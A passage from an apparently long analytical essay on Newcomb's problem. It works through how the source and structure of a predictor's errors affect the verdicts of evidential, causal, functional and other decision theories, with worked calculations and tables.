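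With independent noise, the predictor must never be wrong before the noise is added, so it has to foresee every hesitation and late change of mind. In effect, the predictor is perfect, but an assistant sometimes puts the wrong thing in the box. We can easily stipulate this in a thought experiment, but it is unlikely to be true of a predictor that learned to predict people by studying them, because its mistakes would come mostly from what it had failed to notice about them.

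### Different kinds of noise

Even "a perfect forecast plus random noise" doesn't fully specify the source of the errors, because the noise could take several forms. The table assumes that the people the predictor always misreads take one box as often as everyone else, and that one-boxers are equally common every day.

| What goes wrong | r1 | r2 | a | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of forecasts are flipped | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
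| A fair coin replaces 20% of forecasts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "Two boxes" replaces 20% of forecasts | 0.8 | 1 | 1 − 0.2q | 0.8 |
| The predictor always misreads one person in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| All forecasts are flipped on one day in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Only the top two rows describe independent noise as defined above. They are equivalent because a fair coin agrees with the forecast it replaces half the time, so replacing a fifth of the forecasts makes a tenth of all forecasts wrong.

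If "two boxes" replaces a fifth of the forecasts, every mistake is about a one-boxer, and overall accuracy is 90% only when half of the people take one box. Yet J is still 0.8, and that is no coincidence. Suppose the predictor replaces a share n of its correct forecasts at random, and that each replacement is "one box" with probability b. Then

r1 = 1 − n + n·b

r2 = 1 − n·b

J = r1 + r2 − 1 = 1 − n

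The b cancels, so an evidential decision theorist needs to know how many forecasts the noise replaces, but not what replaces them.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that number. With "two boxes" as the replacement, a = 1 − n·q, so an overall accuracy of 0.9 requires q = 0.1/n. If half of the people take one box, the predictor has replaced a fifth of its forecasts. If 20% do, it has replaced half of them, and J is 0.5. If 10% do, it has replaced them all, which makes it the constant predictor again. This kind of noise is plausible, since a machine that sometimes fails to load the money would produce it. Someone told that such a machine was right 90% of the time would need the base rate to tell whether it had a minor fault or never loaded the money.

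If everyone plays once, a predictor that always misreads the same tenth of the population looks just like one whose errors are independent noise. Two rounds would distinguish them, because the predictor would be right both times about 81% of people if its errors were independent and about 90% if it always misread the same people. A person it has misread once has a 10% chance of being misread again in the first case and is certain to be in the second. If she knows that it always misreads her, she should take both boxes under both causal and evidential decision theory, because she will get $1,001,000, whereas taking one box would get her nothing. If she only suspects it, with credence m, then J is 1 − 2m, and under evidential decision theory she should take both boxes only if m exceeds 0.4995.

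The predictor with bad days satisfies most of the definition, since its errors are unrelated to who is playing or what they choose. But the errors may still be related to what a player knows. A player who has seen the morning's one-boxers leave with nothing can infer that today is a bad day, and she should take both boxes.

### Accuracy that comes from a filter

The "imperfect Newcomb" program in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* gets its 80% accuracy from reweighting rather than from noise of this sort. The reweighting acts as a filter that keeps four fifths of the runs in which forecast and choice match and one fifth of the runs in which they don't. All the correlation comes from this filter, and the two accuracies are equal only because the forecasts start out evenly divided.

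If only 10% of the forecasts are "one box" to begin with and the choices are still evenly divided, 1,000 runs that survive the filter divide up as follows:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| **Takes both boxes** | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The predictor's overall accuracy is still 80%, and so is the share of correct forecasts in each column. But a chooser needs the accuracy in each row, which is only 31% for one-boxers and 97% for two-boxers. One-boxing now averages $3.08 and two-boxing $1.27, so one-boxing's lead has shrunk from the published $5 to $1.81. Two-boxing has the higher average if fewer than about 2.9% of the initial forecasts are "one box".

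The filter also lowers the share of one-box choices, from half of the original runs to 26% of the surviving ones, because most one-box choices did not match the forecast. Independent noise could not change this share. A program that models such noise would draw the choice first, with any bias, then draw an error with probability 1/5, and compute the forecast from the two. It would not need an initial distribution of forecasts, which could be set wrongly, and its accuracy would be 0.8 for both choices.

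A casino could run the published program literally. It would toss a coin for each forecast and, after the player had chosen, void 80% of the games in which the forecast was wrong and 20% of those in which it was right. The record of completed games would show 80% accuracy for each choice. But a player's choice would affect whether her game counted. If voided games paid nothing, taking one box would bring $4 on average and taking both $1.50, so even a causal decision theorist would take one box. The paper uses this filtering only to calculate and doesn't propose such a casino, but an accuracy figure taken from the completed games wouldn't show how the casino worked.

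### The judge of character

A more realistic predictor is a good judge of character. She works out what sort of person you are, predicts that you will act in character, and is wrong exactly when you don't. Her errors follow the same pattern as those of the childhood tests, except that people usually know more about their own character than about tests they took at age eight.

A man might be 99% likely to take both boxes and know this about himself. The judge sees that he is a clear two-boxer and leaves the box empty. If he does take only one box, she won't have foreseen it, so he will get nothing. His choice is no evidence about the box, so he should take the $1,000 under both evidential and causal decision theory. A confirmed one-boxer could argue in the same way that her box is full whatever she does, so she may as well take both. But if she acts on this argument, she has reason to doubt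 that she was ever a confirmed one-boxer, and a good judge of character might have doubted it too.

A predictor with better tools may still do no better than this. Suppose it can run a simulation that is 90% accurate for each choice, and that it faces 1,000 people like this man, of whom 10 take one box and 990 take both. The simulation would be wrong about one of the 10 and 99 of the 990, for a total of 100 mistakes, while predicting that everyone takes both boxes would produce only 10. Even when the simulation shows somebody taking one box, the predictor should still forecast two, because the simulation shows this for 108 people and only 9 of them do it. Similarly, weather forecasters in a desert will be right more often if they always predict no rain than if they follow a 90% reliable model.

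In general, a predictor that aims to be right as often as possible should ignore such a simulation whenever the rarer choice is less common than the simulation's mistakes. So one also has to know the predictor's aim. If it reports what the simulation shows, J is 0.8 for this man and evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. If it aims to be right as often as possible, J is zero and the theory recommends taking both.

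One can object that rare behaviour need not be hard to predict. A fire alarm is silent almost all the time, but anybody who understands how it works expects it to sound when there is a fire. If acting out of character also has causes, and they are already present when the predictor looks, the predictor could foresee most of these lapses. Even a predictor that aimed only for the best score would use a simulation on this man if the simulation was wrong less than 1% of the time. It could not foresee a lapse caused by something later, such as a chance event in the brain at the moment of choice. To specify the problem fully, an author who attributes the errors to people acting out of character must also say whether the causes were present when the predictor looked.

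### Errors about people who could go either way

The stakes can affect a predictor's accuracy too. Almost everyone would leave the transparent box if it held one cent, and almost everyone would take both boxes if it held $100,000,000. Each person switches somewhere between those amounts, and near that point a passing distraction could change the decision. A predictor that works by modelling people should do worst there, because they have no settled preference for it to detect.

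If that is right, a predictor that is 90% accurate with one pair of prizes might not be 90% accurate with another. Calculations that reduce the large prize to $10,000 and leave the accuracy at 90% assume that it would be. This is a safe assumption if the errors are independent noise, since a careless assistant is equally careless whatever the prizes. If the predictor is a psychologist, the assumption is doubtful, because the smaller prize would bring more people close to their switching point.

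Someone who feels torn between the options therefore has some evidence that the predictor is less reliable about her than about most people. She would need a lot of evidence to change the evidential verdict at the usual payoffs. If the predictor is right about torn people only 51% of the time, whichever option they choose, J is 0.02 and the evidential expected value of taking one box is still $19,000 higher than that of taking both.

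How far people trust a predictor's record also depends on what they imagine the predictor to be. If a superintelligence and a doctoral student in psychology had each made a thousand correct forecasts, their records would be the same, but many people would suspect that the student had been lucky or had been given easy subjects. Some two-boxers may choose as they do because they picture a clever psychologist whom an unusual person could outwit, and some one-boxers because they picture something closer to a mirror. These different pictures don't explain the dispute over Newcomb's problem, however, because Lewis would take both boxes at any level of reliability, and an evidential decision theorist will take one box even when the student is the predictor, if J is above 0.001.

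### Choosing when the source is unknown

The main reply to the critic in the Less Wrong discussion was that this problem is no different from any other. Every model leaves out details that could determine the outcome as easily as your decision does. Learning those details would help you decide, but until you learn them, you have to reason from the facts you know.

The reply can be worked out numerically for the hardest of the critic's cases. Suppose a woman knows that she had the one-box profile as a child. She has credence s that the predictor is the noisy simulator and credence 1 − s that it used the childhood tests. Her choice doesn't affect s, because people with her profile take one box equally often in both cases. Her probability of a full box is 0.9 × s + (1 − s) if she takes one box and 0.1 × s + (1 − s) if she takes both. The difference, 0.8 × s, has the same form as for someone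 who suspects a constant predictor, so the threshold for taking one box is again one chance in 800, and she can take one box even if she is almost certain that the predictor used the tests.

Finally, the critic asked what credence you should have if you know nothing about the predictor's method. The critic suggested Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight, but acknowledged that nobody can compute it. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know the one correct value of s. At the usual payoffs, the person choosing doesn't need the exact value, only whether it is above or below 1/800.

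Before that, the critic had offered the other side a compromise. The "natural correction" assumes that you know only the 90% figure and no relevant difference between yourself and the people in the record. The critic took this to mean that the predictor is always right at first and then changes a tenth of its answers. The two assumptions do give the same probabilities to someone who knows nothing else. They differ if she then finds her childhood test results in a drawer and learns that the predictor had a copy. If the changes are independent noise, the results are irrelevant and her probability that the predictor is right is still 0.9 whichever choice she makes. If she had only the natural correction, it no longer applies, because she now knows of a difference that might matter. An author who wants the 90% to hold whatever the chooser learns about herself has to stipulate the noise.

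## Whether the mechanism matters once the probabilities are fixed

Suppose an author has settled all the probabilities. The predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and the chooser's own probability that it is right about her, given everything she knows, is also 0.9 whichever choice she makes. The author can still decide how the predictor works. It might use statistics about other people in her category, use a psychological test she took as a child, or simulate her deliberation perfectly, with independent noise then reversing a tenth of the forecasts. For her probability to stay at 0.9 in the first two cases, she must not know her category or test result, and her inclinations must not reveal them.

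Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000 with all three predictors, because these values depend only on how likely the box is to be full given each act. The best reason for ignoring the mechanism is that it can matter to the chooser only by changing what her choice indicates about the box, and the stated probabilities already fix that. Nine in ten one-boxers get the million whether the predictor studied their brains or their birthplaces.

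Standard causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in all three cases, because doing so gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Neal retells a story of Nozick's that shows why. The opaque box has no back, and a friend of yours is standing behind it. She isn't allowed to speak, but you know she would want you to take both boxes whether she saw a million dollars or nothing. Her advice would be the same however the predictor reached its forecast.

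Neal accepts this reasoning when the predictor uses categories. He argues that your choice and the forecast are then correlated only because you are uncertain about their common causes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor forecasts the townspeople's choices with about 80% accuracy, but you don't know what information it uses. It may have the church membership lists, or everyone's bowling scores. Neal thinks that if you knew which causes linked your choice to the forecast, you should clearly take both boxes. This is true of every set of causes you might discover, so he concludes that you should take both boxes even if you don't know the causes.

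### Finding out what the predictor knew

An evidential decision theorist can reject that last step. Neal reports a dispute about it between John Pollock and Arif Ahmed. In Pollock's story, the predictor relies on a gene, and the chooser can take a genetic test before she chooses. If she takes it, she learns from the result what is in the opaque box and should then take both boxes. Since she would do so whatever the result, Pollock concludes that she should take both boxes without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Ahmed replies that she faces different problems before and after the test. Her choice is a sign of what is in the opaque box only before the test, so she can rationally choose differently afterwards.

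The test does lead evidential decision theory to some strange places. Suppose half of people have each variant and 90% of each half choose as their variant suggests. If asking for the test is no sign of which variant she has, her expected payoff from taking it and then both boxes is

0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

That is $399,000 less than she expects from taking one box untested, so she should refuse the test even if it is free. But perhaps most people who would ask for the test have the one-box variant. If asking is as good a sign of that variant as one-boxing is, then taking the test and then both boxes is worth $901,000, and she should pay up to $1,000 for the test. Neal considers a similar purchase in the smoking lesion case and calls it clearly irrational, because the buyer will do the same thing whatever she learns.

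No such test exists for the noisy simulation, because with independent noise, nothing the chooser could learn about herself would break the link between her choice and the forecast. So evidential decision theory treats the mechanisms differently when the chooser can get further information, although it gives the same verdict on all three when she can't.

### When the chooser may be the simulation

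The friend behind the box gives good advice only to someone standing in front of it. Neal argues that if the predictor simulates your thoughts, you can't be sure you are standing there, and that causal decision theory then recommends taking one box.

To be right about nearly everyone, a predictor would have to anticipate even a stray memory or a broken pencil lead that tips someone's decision. Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation could do this. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view, a simulation detailed enough to deliberate as you do is conscious, and neither it nor you can tell from the inside which one is the simulation.

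What your choice causes depends on which of the two you are. If you are the real chooser, taking one box costs $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the causal gain from one-boxing is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

He gets this figure for any level of accuracy. In his version, mistakes happen because the real chooser sometimes departs from the simulation, whose choice always determines what goes into the box. Noise added after the simulation reduces the gain. If the noise leaves a forecast alone with probability p, then a simulation that takes one box fills the real box with probability p, and one that takes both fills it with probability 1 − p. Its choice makes a difference of 2p − 1. Let h be your probability of being the simulation. One-boxing has the higher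 causal value when

(2p − 1) × h × $1,000,000 > (1 − h) × $1,000

For h = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the left side is $400,000 and the right side is $500, so one-boxing is better by $399,500, which is $100,000 less than Neal's figure. The source of the errors therefore affects the causal calculation here, even when the predictor's accuracy for each choice is the same.

The table gives the causal gain from one-boxing for other values.

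| Probability of being the simulation (h) | p = 0.51 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −$979 | −$199 | $1 |
| 0.01 | −$790 | $7,010 | $9,010 |
| 0.5 | $9,500 | $399,500 | $499,500 |

With a large prize of $1,000,000 and p = 0.9, a causal decision theorist should take one box if h, her credence that she is the predictor's simulation, exceeds 1 in 801. If the large prize is $10,000, h has to exceed 1 in 9. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, and the prize is $1,000,000, she should take one box whenever p is above 0.5005, the same threshold that evidential decision theory gives.

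The chooser still follows causal decision theory and counts only what her act might cause, but she is no longer sure that the predictor has already filled the box. Neal concedes that this uncertainty may violate the terms of Newcomb's problem. If it does, he would say that the problem is impossible with a nearly perfect predictor.

One can also resist the argument by denying that h is above zero. If a simulation of thought has no experience, someone who is having experiences knows that she isn't one. Neal thinks she should then take both boxes, as she would with a predictor that uses categories. Quantum theory is another obstacle, because it doesn't allow anybody to copy the complete state of a brain without disturbing it. Neal suspects that a good enough copy is possible in principle, but that for some people it would often choose differently from the original. A causal decision theorist's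 verdict on the noisy simulation therefore depends on beliefs about minds and brains that she can't get from an accuracy figure.

### What the simulation cares about

The calculation also assumes that the simulation wants the real chooser to be rich. The simulation will not get any of the money itself, since the predictor will presumably switch it off. Neal grants that if the simulation cared only about itself, you should choose as if you were real, and causal decision theory would again recommend taking both boxes.

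He finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation thinks almost exactly as the real person does and is never sure that it isn't her. He also doubts that the attitude is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared about herself but not about people very like her would have no reason to care about her own future.

A selfish chooser can answer that her future self is a different case from her duplicate. Her future self will remember this choice and spend the money, while the simulation's life ends without a cent. She could also cite Neal's own conditions for a Newcomb problem, which exclude any wish to affect what another participant receives. If the simulation and the real chooser are two participants, the concern he relies on looks like a wish of exactly that kind. (He may have meant the condition to cover only people who play on other occasions.)

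However, the simulation needs to care only slightly about the real chooser for one-boxing to come out ahead. Suppose it values a dollar in the real chooser's hands at c times a dollar of its own. With h = 0.5 and p = 0.9, one-boxing has the higher causal value if c × $800,000 exceeds $1,000, which means c must be above 1/800. Someone who would give up a dollar to get her duplicate a hundred has a c of at least 1/100, which is more than enough if she would still feel that way as the simulation.

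### Functional decision theory's verdicts

Functional decision theory can recommend one-boxing without assuming that the agent might be the simulation, or that the simulation has experiences or wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome.

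Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If you see 7336 on one, you can be fairly sure what the other shows. In their terms, both displays "subjunctively depend" on the function that the calculators compute. A causal decision theorist imagines her act changing, along with its effects, whereas a functional decision theorist imagines the output of her decision function changing, along with everything that depends on that output in this wider sense, which can include a forecast made yesterday.

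With the noisy simulation, if her function outputs "one box", the simulation also takes one box, and the real box is full with probability 0.9. If her function outputs "both", that probability is 0.1. One-boxing is therefore worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, as in the evidential calculation.

Group statistics are different if the predictor looks only at traits like height and place of birth, because nothing in such a forecast computes the chooser's decision function. She therefore keeps the probability of a full box the same whichever output she imagines, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly that a functional decision theorist smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't evaluate anyone's future decisions. A childhood test seems to belong with the lesion if it recorded only traits that happen to correlate with later choices.

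They defend the distinction with an argument that should appeal to a causal decision theorist. If she could bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, she would do so, because that would cause the million to be there. She would decline an offer to bind herself never to smoke, because it wouldn't protect her from cancer. The same test distinguishes the three predictors. Binding herself before the simulation runs would change its result, but it wouldn't change her height or the answers she gave at age eight. This is a good reason to think the mechanisms differ in some way that matters to decisions. It doesn't show that someone who never bound herself should take one box, since a causal decision theorist can say that the commitment was valuable only because it came before the forecast.

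The table shows the verdicts so far, with the margin for the recommended choice.

| Theory | Group statistics | Old psychological test | Noisy simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box, $799,000 | One box, $799,000 | One box, $799,000 |
| Causal, if she is sure she is real | Both, $1,000 | Both, $1,000 | Both, $1,000 |
| Causal, if she may equally well be the simulation | Both, $1,000 | Both, $1,000 | One box, $399,500 |
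| Functional, if only the simulation runs her procedure | Both, $1,000 | Both, $1,000 | One box, $799,000 |

Neal thinks the group-statistics column is awkward for functional decision theory. Advocates recommend the theory partly because its followers end up richer. But against a predictor that uses categories, followers who take both boxes mostly leave with $1,000, while one-boxers mostly leave with $1 million. If ending up poorer than one-boxers is an objection to causal decision theory, it is also an objection to functional decision theory.

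Functional decision theory could instead recommend one-boxing here if some of the people in the predictor's records had the same decision function as you. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical", but a small overlap would be enough. Suppose the predictor's chance of forecasting one box for you equals the share of one-boxers in its records for your category, and a fraction z of the people in those records had your decision function. Changing that function's output from "both" to "one box" then raises the chance of a full box by z, and the theory recommends one box if z is above 0.001. It is much harder to determine whether anyone else's reasoning counts as the same decision function as yours than to calculate this threshold.

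It is also not obvious that the theory ever does better than causal decision theory. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser might be the simulation, so causal decision theory can recommend one box too. The two theories recommend different choices if the predictor runs the chooser's procedure without creating anyone she might be. Neal says it is hard to know whether this is possible without an adequate understanding of consciousness.

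### Where simulating begins

In *A critique of functional decision theory*, published on Less Wrong, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) makes the best-known objection to this use of mechanisms. He argues that the line between simulating a chooser and merely correlating with her is unclear, and that a theory that relies on it will make implausible jumps.

The childhood test shows the difficulty. A questionnaire about favourite colours is plainly a correlate. We could add questions about money and risk, and then some about puzzles like Newcomb's. A psychologist could then use the answers to work out what the child will conclude as an adult, and finally a computer could do this one step at a time. Somewhere in this series the predictor begins to run the chooser's procedure. If the accuracy is 0.9 throughout, the evidential margin stays at $799,000, while the functional margin rises from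 −$1,000 to $799,000. If dependence is all or nothing, a single added question must produce that whole rise. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor's representation of the agent could be "a set of notes on scratch-paper", which makes it no easier to tell where the change happens.

They do have the materials for a reply, because they hold that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. Write D for the part of J, here 0.8, that depends on the chooser's procedure, and treat the rest as mere correlation. The functional margin for one box is then

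D × $1,000,000 − $1,000

As the test turns into a simulation, D rises gradually from 0 to 0.8. The verdict changes at D = 0.001, where the two choices are equally good, so a tiny change in the predictor makes only a tiny difference to how much better one choice is than the other. Evidential decision theory has a similar threshold at J = 0.001, and few people would call that an implausible jump.

This answers the complaint about jumps better than the complaint about the unclear line, because somebody still has to measure D. An auditor can estimate J by counting full boxes, but finding D requires working out what the predictor would have forecast if a mathematical function had an output that it logically cannot have. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this their theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory. They regard the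 problem as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and people often notice when someone is predicting them. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a later statement of the theory, explains subjunctive dependence in terms of multiple implementations of a function. Taken strictly, that brings the jump back, because a rough model of the chooser either implements her function or doesn't.

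A chooser could also assign a credence to which side of the unclear line the test falls on. If her credence that the test runs her procedure is s, the expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by s × $800,000 − $1,000, so she should take one box if s is above 1/800. This works if there is a fact she doesn't know, but it doesn't help if there is no line, since it's then hard to see what s would be a credence in.

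### Whether the past determines the choice

Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the mechanism a smaller role. On his account, the verdict depends on whether what you do is determined by facts that your decision doesn't causally affect.

He starts with a bet that Ahmed devised. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine all your actions, and you must either raise your arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together determined that you would keep it down.

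| | Keeping it down was inevitable | It wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise your arm** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Keep it down** | $1 | −$10 |

Raising your arm pays $9 more in either column, and you can't affect the past, so you should raise it according to the usual form of causal decision theory. But you are certain to lose $1 if you raise it, because then it wasn't inevitable that you would keep it down, and you are certain to win $1 if you keep it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down. The past works like a perfect predictor, and following dominance leads to a bad choice.

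Kment still thinks that causal reasoning is right in some Newcomb problems. He proposes that you assess an act as evidential decision theory would on the assumption that unaffected facts determine what you do, assess it as causal decision theory would on the opposite assumption, and take a weighted average. The weights depend on how likely you think each assumption is. Suppose the accuracy is 0.9 on both assumptions and the first one gets the same weight, w, for each act. One-boxing then leads by

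w × $799,000 − (1 − w) × $1,000

This is positive if w is above 1/800, so someone who takes determinism at all seriously would take only one box with any of the three predictors, including the one that uses group statistics.

The mechanism can still matter indirectly, as evidence about whether choices are determined in advance. If a simulation is never wrong before noise is added to its output, the causes of each choice were presumably in place when the predictor looked. Group statistics don't provide this evidence, since people's choices could be partly random and still differ on average between groups. A chooser who starts out almost certain that nothing determines her choice might therefore take both boxes if the predictor uses group statistics, but only one if it uses a simulation.

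### What the predictor is believed to know

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, the computer scientist Lê Nguyên Hoang (2020) argues that the verdict depends on the predictor's data. The predictor, Omega, has all the data that the player, Alice, has, and possibly more. Omega calculates the probability that Alice will take one box, then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box, so that it is filled with that probability. Hoang proves that Alice should take both boxes if she doesn't expect the extra data to reduce Omega's uncertainty about her choice enough, and one box if she believes the extra data make Omega nearly omniscient.

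A short calculation shows how much extra knowledge is enough. Let q be Alice's own probability that she will take one box. Before she chooses, she doesn't know ω, but she expects it to average q. She also trusts it, so if she learned ω, she would adopt it as her own probability. Writing E for the average over the values ω might have, she gets

P(full box, given one box) = E(ω²) / q

P(full box, given both) = (q − E(ω²)) / (1 − q)

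Subtracting the second line from the first gives

J = variance of ω / (q(1 − q))

If Omega knows nothing that Alice doesn't, ω is always q, so its variance and J are both 0. If Omega is omniscient, ω is always 0 or 1, and J is 1. When q = 0.5 and Omega's data would move ω to 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, J is 0.0004 and two-boxing comes out $600 ahead. If the data would instead move ω to 0.48 or 0.52 with equal probability, J is 0.0016 and one-boxing comes out $600 ahead. To be right 90% of the time about each choice, Omega would have to end up about 94.7% sure either that she will take one box or that she will take both.

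Hoang compares acts by their expected payoff conditional on each act, as evidential decision theory does. The data matter to his verdict because they determine J. Once an author has fixed both accuracies at 0.9 given everything Alice knows, she doesn't need to know anything more about Omega's database to decide, and she takes one box. A causal decision theorist could accept the whole calculation and still take both boxes.

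### Which disputes are about accuracy

Once both sides agree on the probability of a full box given each act and everything the chooser knows, it is often clear whether they are arguing about accuracy or about decision theory. That agreement resolves Levi's complaint about overall accuracy, worries about which group's record applies to you, and questions about Omega's data. Pollock and Ahmed, however, can agree on how well a gene predicts choices and still disagree about whether a sign of a full box is a reason to act. Kment's weights and functional decision theory's D also depend on something that a complete table of forecasts and choices would leave open.

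Nozick wanted a predictor that was almost certain to be correct, and many people are much more inclined to take one box at an accuracy of 0.9999 than at 0.9. Neither standard theory seems to justify the difference, because evidential decision theory recommends one box at each level and causal decision theory recommends both boxes at each. But if Neal is right that only simulated thought could make a predictor so reliable, then 0.9999 is evidence about the mechanism. Suppose that, on hearing the figure, a causal decision theorist gives some credence to the predictor simulating thought, and thinks that if it does, she is as likely to be the simulation as the real chooser. If she cares what the real chooser receives, she should take one box once that credence passes about 1 in 500. She can therefore consistently take both boxes at 0.9 and one at 0.9999, and a two-boxer who objects would have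 to dispute her view of what it takes to predict a person.

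## How people who randomise or react to the figure affect it

An accuracy figure measures how often forecasts and choices match, so it can change when the choosers change, even if the predictor works as before. Some people might decide by coin flip, and others might change their choice because they heard the figure.

### What it means to predict a coin toss

Suppose you decide to take one box with some probability x, which is 0.5 if you toss a fair coin. *How to formalize predictors*, a post on Less Wrong, lists three things that the predictor could find out about you:

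- It could learn x, without learning how the coin will land.
- It could draw a sample of its own with the same odds, so that it forecasts "one box" with probability x however your coin lands.
- It could foresee how your coin will land, so that its forecast always matches your choice.

If the predictor samples, the forecast matches your choice when both come out as "one box" or both come out as "two boxes":

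P(match) = x² + (1 − x)²

This is 0.5 for a fair coin, 0.68 for x = 0.8 and 0.82 for x = 0.9. The box is full with probability x and you take the thousand with probability 1 − x, so

expected payoff = x × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000

Each extra percentage point of x adds $9,990, and the best plan is x = 1, which means taking one box without tossing anything.

A predictor that foresees the toss gives you the same expected payoff, because you get $1,000,000 when the coin lands for one box and $1,000 when it lands for both. With a fair coin, you can expect $500,500 from either predictor, although the sampling predictor is right half the time and the other is always right. But against the sampling predictor, you have a one-in-four chance of leaving with nothing and a one-in-four chance of leaving with $1,001,000, and neither can happen if the predictor foresees the toss.

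*How to formalize predictors* favours sampling. It argues that foreseeing the outcome demands too much of the predictor, which would have to predict every source of randomness you might use as well as your own thinking. One commenter replied that the right reading depends on the predictor's powers. A mind reader knows only what you know, so before the toss it knows just the odds. A being that could calculate the motion of your hand and the air would foresee how an ordinary coin lands, but it could only sample the result of a coin that depended on quantum events.

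You can also randomise without a coin. Neal suggests taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number, which you are unlikely to know until you work it out. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines a chooser who counts the letters in some phrases that have crossed his mind, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that could simulate his thoughts would also get 27, though the result may seem random to him.

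### Rules for filling the box

A predictor that learns only x still needs a rule for filling the box, because neither forecast is more likely to be right when x = 0.5. The best x depends on that rule.

| Rule | Expected payoff if 0 < x < 1 | Best x |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the box with probability x | $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x) | 1 |
| Leave it empty for anyone who randomises | $1,000(1 − x) | 1 |
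| Fill it if x is at least 0.5 | $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − x) if x ≥ 0.5, otherwise $1,000(1 − x) | 0.5 |
| Fill it unless x is 0 | $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − x) | None |

Aaronson proposes the rule in the top row to show that tossing a coin does not avoid the paradox. The rule gives the same payoffs as sampling. Evidential decision theory recommends x = 1, while causal decision theory recommends x = 0 because nothing you do now affects the box. As Neal observes, the rule therefore preserves the point of Newcomb's problem, although the predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half.

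In a note to his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it forecasts that you will consciously randomise. This removes any motive to randomise, because someone who does so expects less than the $1,000 she could have had by taking both boxes. But Neal calls the rule an unmotivated restriction on how people may choose, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. The article *Newcomb's problem* on the website Arbital objects that the rule violates "algorithm-independence", because your payoff would depend on how you reached your choice as well as on what you chose. It suggests assuming instead that the predictor can foresee coin tosses.

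Nozick's rule also makes it unclear what counts as a mistake. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a woman will toss a coin to decide, so it leaves her opaque box empty, and the toss leads her to take only that box. An auditor who compares the boxes' contents with people's choices would record an error, even though the forecast was right.

If the rule is to fill the box whenever x is at least 0.5, people do best by keeping x as close to 0.5 as they can without going below it. Someone who tosses a fair coin gets the million for certain and the extra thousand half the time, for an expected $1,000,500. Neal mentions that one could score such a predictor by x, if x were observable, and count a one-box forecast as correct whenever x is at least 0.5. The predictor would then always be right about someone who tosses a fair coin, although by the usual standard it is right about her only half the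 time.

If the predictor fills the box unless two-boxing is certain, no best choice exists. Halving x, your probability of one-boxing, always raises your expected payoff a little, but at x = 0 the payoff falls from almost $1,001,000 to $1,000. *How to formalize predictors* treats this as a reason not to let the predictor learn x. One commenter answered that a decision theory only has to rank the available options correctly, and that sometimes no option ranks highest. This seems a good answer, and in practice you lose almost nothing by settling for a choice that isn't the best. If you tossed a fair coin 20 times and took one box only if it landed heads every time, your expected payoff would be about a tenth of a cent short of $1,001,000.

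That example also shows that a predictor can know exactly how likely you are to take one box and still be inaccurate. It fills the box, but you almost certainly take both, so its forecast is wrong more than 99.999% of the time.

### What randomisers do to a predictor's record

A few people who decide by tossing a coin can lower the overall accuracy of a predictor that never misjudges anyone. Suppose that of 1,000 people who face the predictor, 450 have settled on one box, 450 have settled on both, and 100 toss a fair coin and abide by the result. The predictor can always tell which group someone belongs to. If half of the tosses come out in favour of one box, its overall accuracy depends on what it does about the coin-tossers.

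| Treatment of the coin-tossers | r1 | r2 | a | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every box empty | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Draws a sample for each | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Fills every box | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Foresees each toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unless this predictor foresees the coin tosses, all of its errors come from the coins, though someone told that it is 95% accurate would probably blame the predictor for the other 5%. It is right about everyone who has settled on a choice and about half of the coin-tossers, so 95% is the wrong figure for anyone who knows which kind she is. J is 1 if she has settled on a choice and 0 if she will follow a coin, since the box is then equally likely to be full however the coin lands.

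Neal gives an example in which everybody randomises. Half of the people take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor tells the two groups apart perfectly and forecasts each person's more likely choice. It is right 80% of the time about one-boxers and 80% of the time about two-boxers, so the case looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem with r1 = r2 = 0.8.

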